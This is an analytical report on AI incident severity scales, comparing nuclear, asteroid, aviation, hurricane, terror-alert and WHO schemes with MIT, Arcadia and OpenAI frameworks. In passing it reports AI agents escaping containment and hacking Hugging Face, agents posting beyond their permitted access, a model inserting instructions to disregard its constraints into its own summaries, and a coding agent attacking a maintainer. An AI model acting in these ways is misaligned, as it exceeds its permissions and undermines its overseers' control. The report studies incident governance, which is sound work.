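One example of the criterion is an event at Nuclear Fuel Services, a US company, that could have started an uncontrolled nuclear chain reaction but did not. *Meltdown or Mishap?* (Biello, 2008) describes how the US regulator reported it to the IAEA as Level 2. The plant then closed for seven months and the company reorganised.

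### The cap on harmless events

An event that only weakened safeguards can never rate above Level 3, and the cap is lower for activities that could not cause a major accident, such as transporting a small medical source. This cap is hard to reconcile with the tenfold steps between levels. Level 7 is four levels above Level 3, so it should be about 10,000 times as severe. Judged by expected harm, a near miss that could have become a Level 7 disaster therefore belongs at Level 3 only if the chance of that disaster was about 1 in 10,000. If the chance was one in two, the expected harm was 5,000 times what the rating implies.

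The cap is still defensible as a way to inform the public. It stops officials from raising a rating by imagining worse outcomes, and anyone who hears "Level 5" can be sure something serious happened. But it would be dangerous to use the capped rating to decide how hard to investigate. The IAEA avoids that problem by telling governments not to use INES to decide on emergency action or on what plants must report. The long closure at Nuclear Fuel Services also suggests that a low rating need not lead to a weak response.

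INES excludes malicious acts, so it would not rate the equivalent of GTG-1002's spying. Its manual also advises against using ratings to compare the safety of companies or countries, because they report minor events differently and serious events are too rare for useful statistics.

### Fukushima's four ratings

INES had its hardest test in March 2011, when a tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. The INES manual recommends a provisional rating when the facts are incomplete, then a final rating with an explanation of any difference. Japan's nuclear regulator issued four provisional ratings in a month, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2011) later listed them with the reasons for each.

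| Date in 2011 | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 11 | 3 | Emergency cooling no longer worked at two reactors |
| March 12 | 4 | After an explosion, officials judged that more than 0.1% of the radioactive material in a reactor core had escaped |
| March 18 | 5 | Fuel damage at two more reactors, and a release of several per cent of the material in a core |
| April 12 | 7 | Estimates of the total release to the air: 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels |

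In April 2011, Japan raised its rating of the Fukushima nuclear accident from Level 5 to Level 7. According to Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011), the rating rose because of new data about radiation already released, while conditions at the plant had not changed. The Japanese government conceded that it should have raised the rating sooner. A provisional rating is useful only if officials keep revising it, and after a month at Level 5, the jump looked like either a new disaster or a cover-up.

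Officials also changed how they grouped the reactors. The Level 7 rating treated the accidents at three reactors as one event, whereas each had previously had its own Level 5 rating (IAEA, 2011). Grouping them makes sense because one tsunami caused all three accidents, but it cannot explain the whole rise. Even on the lower estimate, the three reactors released an average of more than 120,000 terabecquerels each, so at least one would have passed the Level 7 threshold by itself.

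Level 7 also caused confusion, because it has no upper limit. Japan's industry ministry, METI, stated in its announcement, *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center's headline, *Japan ups Fukushima nuke crisis severity to 7, same as Chernobyl* (2011), gave the correct level, but someone who read only the headline would have misjudged the size of the release by a factor of ten, a difference that normally separates one level from the next. Level 7 covers every release above about 50,000 terabecquerels, so it includes both Fukushima and Chernobyl, which released 5.2 million. A graded scale can therefore still lump together the worst events, where the differences in harm are largest.

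### A magnitude scale with no top level

David Smythe, a British geophysicist, proposed a scale modelled on earthquake magnitudes in response to Fukushima. His formula is M = log₁₀(20R), where R is the release to the air in terabecquerels. An increase of 1 means ten times the release, and the scale has no maximum. The Japanese estimates give Fukushima a magnitude of 6.9 or 7.1, compared with 8.0 for Chernobyl, which reflects a roughly tenfold difference in release that INES ratings don't show.

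Smythe's *Nuclear accidents* gives Fukushima a magnitude of 7.5, which implies a release of about 1.6 million terabecquerels, well above either Japanese estimate. It gives Three Mile Island 7.9, which would mean it released about four-fifths as much as Chernobyl. Smythe defends this partly by accusing the US government and courts of suppressing evidence of how bad the accident was. Readers can reasonably doubt this accusation, and the doubt affects the whole scale, because its magnitudes are calculated from estimates and a decimal point can make a disputed estimate look like a measurement.

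Smythe's scale also cannot rate near misses. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so an event with no release, like the one at Nuclear Fuel Services, gets no magnitude. He improves the top of the scale but drops the safeguards criterion at the bottom. The formula needs a single quantity that captures most of the harm, and it is hard to think of one that would cover stolen files, sexualised photographs and deaths.

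*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) tested INES against the estimated costs of 174 nuclear accidents, counting each death as $6 million. Costs rose by a factor of about 2.7 with each INES level, far less than the tenfold increase in severity that each level is meant to represent. Level 3 and Level 4 events did not differ reliably in cost. To fit the overall pattern, Fukushima would have needed a rating of 10.6, but the scale stops at 7.

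This result is less damaging than it sounds because, as the researchers acknowledge, INES does not measure cost. A company can lose billions on a ruined reactor that released hardly any radioactive material. Missing ratings are a bigger concern. Wheatley and colleagues could find INES scores for only about 40% of the accidents (74% in Western Europe but 20% in North America), and they criticise the IAEA for not publishing a historical database. Hsee's students needed to know both ends of a range before they could judge a score. Newspaper readers need the same help to judge a "Level 4", and a public list of past events at each level would provide it.

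### Why astronomers reworded the asteroid scale

Astronomers adopted the Torino scale in 1999 to rate asteroids and comets that might hit the Earth. It combines the chance of a collision with the damage the collision would do, and runs from 0, for virtually no chance, to 10, for a global catastrophe that is certain to happen. Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* (2005) describes the scale's first five years as a series of controversial warnings about very unlikely impacts.

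After a few nights of observation, astronomers know a new object's path only roughly, and the range of possible paths may include the Earth. More observations narrow the range, which nearly always excludes the Earth in the end. A low rating above zero therefore tends to mean that astronomers have not finished measuring. But the original asteroid scale called objects at levels 2 to 4 "meriting concern", which encouraged people to worry. In MIT's *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*, the scale's creator, Richard Binzel, acknowledges complaints that it was scaring people, "the opposite of what was intended".

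In December 2004, one asteroid reached Level 4 on the asteroid danger scale, the highest rating any had received (*Asteroid Danger Scale Revised to Be Less Alarming*, Los Angeles Times). The following April, astronomers announced new wording for the scale but left its numbers and calculations unchanged. They now describe Levels 2 to 4 as meriting "attention by astronomers" and emphasise that further tracking will very probably lower an object's rating to 0. Astronomers around the world spent nearly a year discussing the changes (MIT News, 2005).

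The new wording is better because it tells each audience whether it needs to act. At Level 3, astronomers should observe the object, and everyone else can wait. The same approach would suit an AI incident that a regulator needs to investigate but that gives the public no reason to act.

The revision seems to have been based on astronomers' experience with the press rather than on an experiment testing how people understood either version. *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised* mentions critics who thought the risks were too complex and variable to reduce to simple numbers and colours. Rewording the scale cannot fully answer them, because a single number still has to express both how likely an impact is and how bad it would be.

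### How aviation treats near misses

Civil aviation uses just three classes, defined in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international flying. BAAI, Malta's air accident investigators, reproduces the definitions in *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*. An accident involves a death, a serious injury, major damage to an aircraft or a missing aircraft. A serious incident is one in which an accident nearly happened. An incident is anything else that affects or could affect the safety of a flight. According to a note in the definitions, an accident and a serious incident differ "only in the result".

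That note is the main reason to study aviation's system. Suppose a controller clears two airliners onto the same runway. It is an accident if they collide and a serious incident if one pilot happens to look up and brakes in time. The controller made the same mistake in both cases, and other airports can learn the same lesson from either one. Investigators who waited for a collision would learn it only after hundreds of people had died.

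A more recent definition, in *Serious Incident*, replaces "nearly occurred" with "a high probability of an accident". This is an improvement because "nearly" can refer to how close two aircraft came, which may be partly luck, whereas "high probability" requires an investigator to judge what would usually happen in those circumstances. It also excludes far-fetched disasters. For the same reason, a claim about potential harm should name what would have had to be different.

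According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention?*, the investigations aim only to prevent future accidents and do not assign blame or deal with liability. The country in charge should produce a preliminary report within 30 days. Police and courts can hold their own inquiries, so a negligent airline can still be held responsible. But a pilot who reports a near miss has less to fear from the safety investigators, who depend on such reports because a near miss may leave no wreckage.

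Aviation's classes distinguish poorly between small and large accidents. A passenger breaking a leg in turbulence and an airliner crashing with everyone on board both count as accidents. The system still works because investigators record other facts separately. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance*, a summary by the international pilots' federation, lists what a country must send to the International Civil Aviation Organization after an investigation, including the event's class, phase of flight and type, such as loss of control or a mid-air collision. Analysts can therefore study runway mistakes across all three classes, whether or not anybody was hurt. A severity scale for AI could likewise record the cause separately from the severity level, so that misuse and unintended model actions stay distinct.

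### How a wind scale misleads people about water

The Saffir-Simpson scale puts hurricanes into five categories by their maximum sustained wind. Herb Saffir and Bob Simpson created it in the early 1970s, according to The Weather Network's *Study urges forecasters to adopt new hurricane intensity scale*. Wind speed is sensible to measure and suits a scale with clear thresholds, but water, which the scale doesn't measure, causes most hurricane deaths.

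Storm surge, the seawater that a storm pushes ashore, caused 49% of deaths from Atlantic storms in the United States between 1963 and 2012, while rain caused 27% and wind only 8%. These figures come from a study by Edward Rappaport, then deputy director of the US National Hurricane Center, cited in the University of South Florida's *USF professor leads push for hurricane scale to include storm surge flood risk*. Hurricane Katrina probably accounts for a large part of the surge deaths, but the pattern does not depend on that one storm. Scientific American reports that water also caused about 90% of hurricane deaths between 2013 and 2023, after Katrina.

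The category was also a poor guide to which storms would kill many people. Six of the ten deadliest storms in Rappaport's data were Category 1 or weaker when they reached land, and only three were Category 3 or above, according to Fox Weather's *Storm surge from hurricanes, tropical storms kills more in US than wind*. National Geographic recounts that Tropical Storm Allison, which never became a hurricane, killed 23 people when it flooded Texas in 2001. A surge specialist at the National Hurricane Center told The Christian Science Monitor, in *With storms like Sandy, it's the flooding, not the wind, that gets you*, that there is "no relationship" between a storm's wind category and its surge. That is probably a little too strong, since wind drives the surge, but the storm's size and the coast's shape can matter more.

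These figures show that the scale leaves out the main danger, but not that it has misled anyone, because people might ignore the category and listen to flood warnings. Wind might even have killed fewer people because the scale taught them to prepare for it. Hurricane Florence provides more direct evidence. As it approached the Carolinas in 2018, its wind weakened from Category 4 to Category 1, and some residents cancelled their plans to leave, according to Mother Jones' *What We Talk About When We Talk About Hurricanes*. Florence then stayed over North Carolina for days and dropped up to 36 inches of rain. The University of South Florida attributes 55 deaths to its flooding. Jennifer Collins, a hurricane researcher there, has found that people often use the category to decide whether to evacuate, and that a Category 1 may not alarm them.

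The Saffir-Simpson scale ranks wind correctly, but the public treated its wind rating as a danger rating. This was predictable because the category was the simplest number in the forecast. Collins and other researchers want a scale that also covers surge and rain. One way to combine these measures is the INES rule, which gives an event the highest rating it receives on any criterion. Under that rule, Florence's rain would have kept its rating high while the wind dropped. An AI scale that measured only money lost, or only the number of files taken, would likewise miss other kinds of harm.

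### Why the United States dropped its terror colours

The US government introduced a colour-coded terrorism alert in March 2002. Its five levels ran from green, for low risk, through blue, yellow and orange to red, for severe risk. By 2009 the government had never lowered the national level to green or blue, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. The Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* page for November 2, 2010 still listed the country at yellow and airlines at orange. Two of the five levels therefore went unused, and an alert that is always at least yellow gives people very little information about the risk on any given day.

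Officials had a good reason never to lower the threat level. If they had lowered it to green and an attack had followed, they would have been blamed, but leaving it at yellow didn't put their jobs at risk. Any scale set by people who fear that kind of blame will tend to rise and stay high.

In July 2009, Janet Napolitano, the secretary of homeland security, asked a bipartisan task force to review the colour-coded alert system. Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow* quotes the task force's finding of public indifference at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009) notes that some critics had complained that the government used the alert for political ends. The task force still thought that the country needed a warning system. The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe* reports that its members disagreed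 about whether to abolish the colours but wanted blue to become the normal level. They also wanted the government to lower a raised level within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up.

According to excerpts in Security Debrief, the task force also found that the system had no dedicated staff in a crisis, and called for criteria for changing the level and a procedure for applying them. Without written criteria, outsiders could not check whether a change from yellow to orange was justified, so it is unsurprising that some suspected political motives.

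The security specialist Bruce Schneier had identified another flaw in 2003. His *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* compares the colours with DEFCON, the US military's five readiness levels. Each unit has specific things to do when DEFCON changes, but when the colour changed, the public could only worry or follow advice to buy plastic sheeting and duct tape.

The government replaced the colour-coded alerts in 2011. According to City of Miramar's *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System*, under the new system it issues an alert only when it has information about a specific or credible threat, and labels the threat "elevated" or "imminent". Each alert also expires on a set date unless officials extend it, which spares them the difficult decision to end a warning.

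Schneier's criticism applies less to INES, which is mostly used to inform people about events that are over or that trained staff are already handling under other rules. The IAEA deliberately keeps it separate from emergency action. A warning is meant to change what people do, so it fails if they cannot tell what to do differently. This matters for AI incidents because one rating may have to serve both newspaper readers, who need only a sense of how serious the incident is, and a company's security staff, who need to know whether to shut something down.

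### The WHO's single alarm and its new top level

For years, the World Health Organization (WHO) had only one formal alarm for outbreaks, a "public health emergency of international concern". Its director-general either declared one or did not. The same label applied to Covid-19, which killed millions, and to mpox, which killed far fewer.

The all-or-nothing choice caused trouble early in the Covid-19 pandemic. On January 23, 2020, the committee advising the WHO on the new virus was divided over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. It criticised the choice as too binary and suggested an intermediate level of alert. The WHO declared an emergency a week later. An intermediate level would have let the divided committee recommend an alert without recommending an emergency. It is hard to know whether this would have saved lives, since some governments did little even after the declaration.

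In June 2024, member countries agreed to change the International Health Regulations, the binding rules behind the alarm, and the changes took effect on September 19, 2025. MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) reports that they allow the WHO to declare a "pandemic emergency" as its new highest alert. Rau's *New Definition of Pandemic Emergency* (IAS) lists the conditions. A communicable disease has to spread widely across countries, overload health systems, cause significant social and economic disruption, and require rapid international action. A high risk of the first three is enough, so the WHO can act before hospitals are full. In the terms used for AI incidents, this is an escalation trigger that can apply before anyone confirms the harm.

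The new level distinguishes an outbreak like Covid-19 from one like mpox, which the existing alarm alone could not do. But the 2020 committee had asked for a level below that alarm, and governments added one above it. Experts who are unsure whether an outbreak has become an international emergency still face the same yes-or-no choice.

Politics also limits the reach of the amendments. The United States started the process that led to them (Burci, 2026, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*), but later rejected them, as did a few other countries. South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries that considers the rejection misguided, says these countries mainly wanted to keep control over their own health security. The WHO can still declare a pandemic emergency that affects them, but the new rules do not bind their governments.

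### Design lessons

- Rate weakened safeguards as well as harm, and use whichever rating is higher, as INES does.
- Publish the quantity behind a top rating and a list of past events at each level. Fukushima and Chernobyl shared Level 7 despite a tenfold difference in what they released.
- Issue provisional ratings early, revise them promptly and decide in advance which linked events to rate together. Japan's month at Level 5 made new data look like a new disaster.
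- Word the low levels for the people who have to act on them. The Torino scale's original phrase for levels 2 to 4, "meriting concern", alarmed people needlessly, so astronomers changed it to "meriting attention by astronomers".
- Investigate near misses as seriously as accidents, without blame, and record the type of event separately from its severity, as aviation does.
- Do not let one easily measured quantity stand for the whole danger, as wind does on the Saffir-Simpson scale.
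- Give every warning level written criteria, an action and an end date. The US terror colours had none of these.
- Add levels where decision-makers hesitate. The WHO's committee hesitated below the existing alarm, and the new level is above it.

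## Severity schemes already proposed for AI

The OECD's monitor of AI news has a severity field for each event. In its entry on the July break-in, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the field reads "AI incident", a label that separates events that did harm from events that only might have. At least one other entry covers the same attack, but it lists the harm as property damage, while this one lists disruption of critical infrastructure.

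Other schemes make finer distinctions, but for different purposes. MIT rates how much harm each incident did. Francesca Gomez and colleagues, most of them at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, try to identify the incidents that need an international response. OpenAI has a timetable for publishing reports of its models' misbehaviour, which is easy to mistake for a severity scale.

### How MIT rates harm

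MIT's AI Incident Tracker covers every event in the AI Incident Database. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of the categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy, are based on a taxonomy from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each incident has a rating in every category, so a voice-cloning scam can be severe financially and negligible environmentally.

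A language model rates the incidents from the database's reports, using software that Arcola AI built and runs. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses a copy of the results from June 2026, which had 1,498 incidents and only the original ten categories. In each category, the model separately rates direct harm, indirect harm and harm it infers from the description, which makes 30 ratings per incident. Ratings run from 0 to 5, and the paper treats 0 as no recorded severity. An incident from 2018 that harmed airline passengers and crew has a 4 for direct physical harm, and one that harmed warehouse workers has a 2. A case from 2015 involving children has a 1 for physical harm but a 3 for malicious content.

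Most ratings are low. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents (78%) are rated 1 and only 10 are rated 5. MIT's negligible level includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so many of the 1,166 may have had nothing to do with money. The ratings therefore don't show that AI incidents rarely cost anyone much money. Charting small losses together with irrelevant cases will make almost any kind of harm look rare and mild.

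MIT reports that the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. The most important figures in the forthcoming article with the details will be how often the experts agreed with each other and how often the model agreed with them on serious incidents. If the experts chose the same level only 60% of the time, matching them would be a modest achievement. And if the ratings for direct financial harm are right, a program that always answered "1" would be correct for 78% of incidents but would miss every large loss.

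MIT warns that the scale does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs. The scale also has no category for a failed safeguard. A break-in where an agent entered a hospital's network and left without touching anything would probably get mostly negligible ratings, as would the intelligence report that nearly led to military action. MIT has a separate framework for national security that covers how novel, imminent and autonomous a threat was, but the harm ratings do not include these factors.

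### Why ranked levels should not be averaged

Giudici and colleagues explain why it is a mistake to average thousands of ratings from 1 to 5 and compare the averages across companies or years. The ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank incidents but do not establish that the step from 1 to 2 is as big as the step from 4 to 5.

Averaging severity ratings treats the steps between levels as equal, which can make the less harmful record look worse. Suppose one company has two incidents, rated 1 and 4, and another has two incidents, both rated 3. Their averages are 2.5 and 3, so the second company looks worse. But if each level is ten times as bad as the one below, as the designers of the nuclear scale intended, the first company's incidents add up to 1 + 1,000 = 1,001 units of harm and the second's to 100 + 100 = 200. The first company's record is then about five times worse.

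Some comparisons don't depend on how far apart the levels are. For example, the first company had one incident at level 4 and the second had none. The counts at each level, the share of incidents at level 4 or above, and the median level are all safe to report.

Averages are hard to avoid even for people who know the problem. Giudici and colleagues use a score that is meant to respect the ordering without assuming distances. For each category of harm, they plot the ratings against the share of incidents at or below each one, then measure the area under the curve. But they space the six ratings evenly along the axis, and with even spacing the area comes to:

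score = (average rating + 0.5) ÷ 6

If every incident were rated 1, the score would be exactly 0.25. Direct environmental harm, where nearly every rating is 1, scores 0.2499. The score is therefore the average in another form, with the same hidden assumption.

The paper's main method has a different problem. It applies a version of the Gini index, a measure of inequality best known for incomes, to the number of incidents at each severity level. The index is high when most incidents are at one level, whichever level that is. Environmental harm ranks highest because nearly all of its incidents are rated negligible. It scores 0.461, and a category with every incident at one level would score 0.462. Malicious content ranks lowest because more of its incidents reach the higher levels. Giudici and colleagues suggest that the top categories may deserve closer examination, but they also caution that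 a high value does not by itself mean greater severity. The caution is more relevant to setting priorities than the suggestion.

### Eight gates for deciding what to escalate

Gomez and colleagues designed their scheme to produce a decision. As Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, the aim is to pick out incidents that countries need to contain together, early enough for that to help. Assessors take an incident through eight criteria in order:

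1. **Cause.** Did AI contribute to the incident, and how confident are the assessors?
2. **Scope.** Does existing law exclude this kind of event, as it often does for military uses? The framework adds no exclusions of its own.
3. **Immediate triggers.** Did a model help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Did anyone steal a model's weights? Did a developer lose control of a model?
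4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, the assessors rate them together as an incident cluster.
5. **Harm.** What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. **Spread.** Does containing the incident take international coordination?
7. **Irreversibility.** Did permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
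8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate. An incident is escalated if it meets one of the immediate triggers, or if it reaches level 4 and spreads across borders. "Alert" means sharing information or offering help would be worthwhile, for instance after a revealing near miss. "Discard" means no international response is needed.

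The immediate triggers differ most from current law because they apply before anyone has confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues think three conditions together justify this: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results, as with stolen weights. International health rules similarly require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

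The researchers considered 27 factors and deliberately left out intent, because assessors can rarely establish it in the first hours and the health rules apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Omitting intent is sensible when deciding whom to call, but it would be a mistake in a public record of incidents, where readers need to know whether the cause was a spy or a poorly contained test.

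### What happened to ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested the gates on ten documented cases. For each case, they asked whether the framework would have triggered escalation, at which gate, and on what evidence available at the time. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

| Incident | Outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
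| GTG-1002's spying with Claude Code | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | Escalate | Severe harm, once grouped |
| An open database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, which exposed about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm to users of several companies' chatbots | Escalate | Severe harm, once grouped |
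| A coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its code | Alert | A sign of wider risk, without severe harm |
| An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| AI systems that the Israeli military reportedly used to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI might have revealed the danger but did not cause the shooting |
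| Influence campaigns funded by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency | Escalate | Grouping, spread across borders and irreversible harm |
| More than 280 websites that fed Kremlin-aligned disinformation into AI training data | Escalate | Grouping, spread across borders and irreversible harm |

The framework's outcomes help an official decide whether to contact other governments, but they do not rate severity. A school shooting and the selection of military targets both end in "discard", a word that would be grotesque in a public announcement and would mislead a newspaper reader who wanted to know how bad an event was.

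The immediate trigger for GTG-1002 is unclear. Nobody stole Claude's weights or sought a weapon of mass destruction, so loss of control is the only listed trigger that might apply. But Claude was following its operators' requests. If loss of control includes users tricking a model into doing something forbidden, every successful trick calls for an international response. That reading would also cover OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, which posted where OpenAI meant them only to read. Yet the incident in which a coding agent attacked a maintainer received only an alert, which suggests a narrower reading. Without a written definition of loss of control, assessors can't be expected to agree.

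The choice of cases also limits what the test can establish. All three discarded incidents failed on cause or scope, not because they did too little harm. The ten cases suit Gomez and colleagues' purpose, which was to find serious events that escalation rules miss. They provide much less evidence about false alarms, since none of them resembles a spammed wiki.

The same team designed the framework and judged the results, and no independent panel had set the right answers beforehand. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently, and recommend exercises with a wider range of participants. The two Russian cases share an entry in the AI Incident Database, so the ten cases are not fully independent.

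### Why millions of images stayed at level 3

The framework worked least well for the Grok images and the psychological harm to chatbot users. Neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm, although regulators had treated both as severe.

One reason is the unit of assessment. A single sexualised image might rate 2 or 3, as might one conversation that deepens somebody's delusion. Nobody can tell from a single conversation whether the harm would also have happened without the AI, because the person may already have been ill. Gate 4 deals with this by grouping events that share a cause. Gomez and colleagues rated the images 4 or 5 in aggregate, and the grouped cases then passed the severity test.

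Grouping incidents does not fix the gaps in what the scale measures. Its descriptors did not adequately cover distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity, which were the main harms in both cases. The harms the assessors could rate reached level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for combining categories. The assessors therefore rated the group higher because they judged the harms together to be worse than any one alone. That judgement seems reasonable, but another team could use the same descriptors and rate the group at level 3.

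The nuclear scale's rule of taking the highest rating on any criterion has the same weakness, since an event rated 3 on five criteria is still rated 3 overall. Adding the levels together would repeat the mistake of treating ranks as quantities. A written rule, such as raising an event one level when it reaches level 3 in several categories, would at least let outsiders see and dispute how the levels are combined.

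Gomez and colleagues assessed the state of regulation in April 2026 and took their harm categories from MIT, whose June data still had no category for psychological harm or child abuse. MIT's new categories may help, and rating the two cases again with all 13 categories would show how much of the gap remains.

Gomez and colleagues also want ratings to reflect who was harmed. The law treats a fake sexual image of a child differently from one of an adult, and a chatbot that agrees with a delusion is more dangerous to someone with psychosis. Some developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but severity ratings do not include this information.

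### Four ways that rules miss serious incidents

Gomez and colleagues used the test to identify four design patterns that lead to under-detection. They attribute all four to the fact that a trigger works only if someone has defined the harm and someone has the data to detect it.

The AI Act and SB 53 mostly wait for confirmed harm, even for dangers whose results a company cannot see. If a chatbot helps somebody make a poison, its developer can see the conversation but not the victim, and the hospital treating the victim has no access to the conversation. Developers also have the least incentive to report, which Gomez and colleagues consider a good argument for making reports mandatory.

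**Assessing incidents one at a time** can mean that thousands of images an hour never count as a reportable incident. DORA, the EU's law on computer failures in the financial sector, addresses this problem by making firms combine related incidents with the same root cause. Applying this rule to AI would be harder because related incidents can involve several developers, who would need to share data. Even combining incidents across developers would not have caught the Russian influence campaigns, which intelligence agencies and journalists discovered without any signal from the developers' systems.

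The EU's rule on fundamental rights sets a threshold that companies can't test in practice. To apply it, a company would have to list the relevant obligations, decide what breaches each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data, all before the deadline. California's thresholds are easy to test but very high. DORA's are also measurable but much lower. They include effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours, and costs above €100,000.

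Psychological harm from chatbots happens every day in many countries. If its existence alone triggered escalation, officials would be alerted constantly, but without any trigger they would never hear about it. Gomez and colleagues propose a way to treat this continuing harm as an event, adapted from banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Chatbot harm would be escalated when its frequency or severity changed abnormally.

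This last proposal needs data that barely exist. OpenAI counts users with psychiatric risk factors. Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential" and found severe cases in fewer than 1 in 1,000, with the rate rising between late 2024 and late 2025. The two companies measure different things, so nobody can combine or compare their figures. Gomez and colleagues propose agreeing on definitions first, then monitoring continuously, and only then setting tolerances.

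A tolerance based on change also has a flaw, because a company whose product harmed many people at a steady rate would never trigger it. If ChatGPT's user base doubled while the share of users at risk stayed at 0.07%, about 500,000 more people would be at risk each week. A fixed ceiling on the number of people affected would cover that case.

### OpenAI's three disclosure tracks

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published rules for disclosing misalignment, its term for AI systems failing to follow human values and safety goals, as Constantin reports in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (2026). Any employee can flag a suspected case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it. According to Fried and Sabin, each case then goes on one of three tracks:

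- "ready for disclosure", which OpenAI will publish within six business days
- "minor investigation", which it will publish within 12 business days
- "larger investigation", which takes longer and is mainly for complex cases that involve third parties

The tracks sort cases by how much OpenAI still has to find out, so a more urgent case can be published later than a less urgent one. An attack on another company would probably go on the slowest track because it involves a third party, while a report that a model had invented earnings figures, a less urgent case, could be published in little over a week.

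It makes sense to investigate a complicated breach before describing it, and publishing details too early could expose a victim's unfixed security flaws. OpenAI says it may issue a first notice before an investigation ends. For a serious case, that notice matters more than the track, but it is optional. An employee who wants to publish a case and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership, so the final decision stays inside the company.

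The deadlines also start only when somebody notices a problem. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes its first six cases as behaviour observed in the previous six months. Fried and Sabin date the earliest case to October, about 11 months before publication. Both can be true if OpenAI discovered that case months after it happened.

The six cases OpenAI published together all involved unreleased models or training runs. In one, a model added unauthorised instructions to 27 summaries of its own work, including some that told it to disregard its constraints. OpenAI did not rank the cases. This fits its stated aim of giving outsiders evidence to examine when deciding how AI development should proceed, since a case that harmed nobody can still be valuable evidence. But outsiders must work out for themselves which cases should worry them most.

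OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan with procedures for deciding whether an event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. The description includes no severity levels, so outsiders cannot check how OpenAI would rate a given case. The framework also sets out numbered risk tiers, but these rate a model's capabilities. The top tier for hacking, for example, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Such a model might never cause an incident, while a much weaker model can cause a grave one, as Grok's image generator did.

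The July attack exposed weaknesses in how OpenAI escalated early warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know how significant this was, and the hacking tests resumed. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It is also working towards tiered responses, with automatic shutdown for severe cases.

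Under one of the new rules, responders who receive the most severe kind of alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule triggers escalation without confirmed harm and tells staff exactly what to do, which the US terror colours never did for the public. But the rule still depends on an alert arriving. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it was not running those monitors on the tests in July.

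## How to build a severity scale and rate incidents on it

Anyone building a severity scale for AI incidents has to decide what the scale is for, what to measure, where each tier starts, how to combine the measurements, how to handle awkward cases and how to respond to each tier. The early decisions constrain the later ones. The steps below build a small illustrative scale, which no organisation uses, and apply it to the seven cases.

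### Decide what the scale is for

Insurers want to know which attacks a policy covers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* describes a proposal for a hurricane-style scale of cyberattacks that would make this clearer. Such a scale can reasonably measure little besides financial loss, because insurers pay claims in money. It would be a poor guide to the severity of the Grok images, whose victims' losses were mostly not financial.

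*Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* looks at how states in a large European security organisation grade cyberattacks. It explains that a priority level helps determine how urgent the response is, who must report and whether to involve leaders. The most common criterion was the size of the effects, with 27 mentions, followed by the institution or sector attacked, with 23. The attacker's capabilities had only 8. That order makes sense in an emergency, because officials can see which hospital is down long before they know how the attacker got in.

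The illustrative scale is meant to let readers compare how much harm incidents did and to help a regulator choose which ones to investigate. A single number may not serve both purposes, because the most harmful incident is not always the one a regulator can learn the most from.

### Choose what to measure

Investigators can check realised harm, but a scale based only on it leaves out near misses. Rating potential harm would cover those too, but it is easy to inflate. Aviation assessors examine safeguards instead of guessing a probability. Under guidance from ICAO (2024), they judge how effective the remaining barriers were between the event and the most credible accident. People can inspect these barriers, though they may still disagree about how strong they were.

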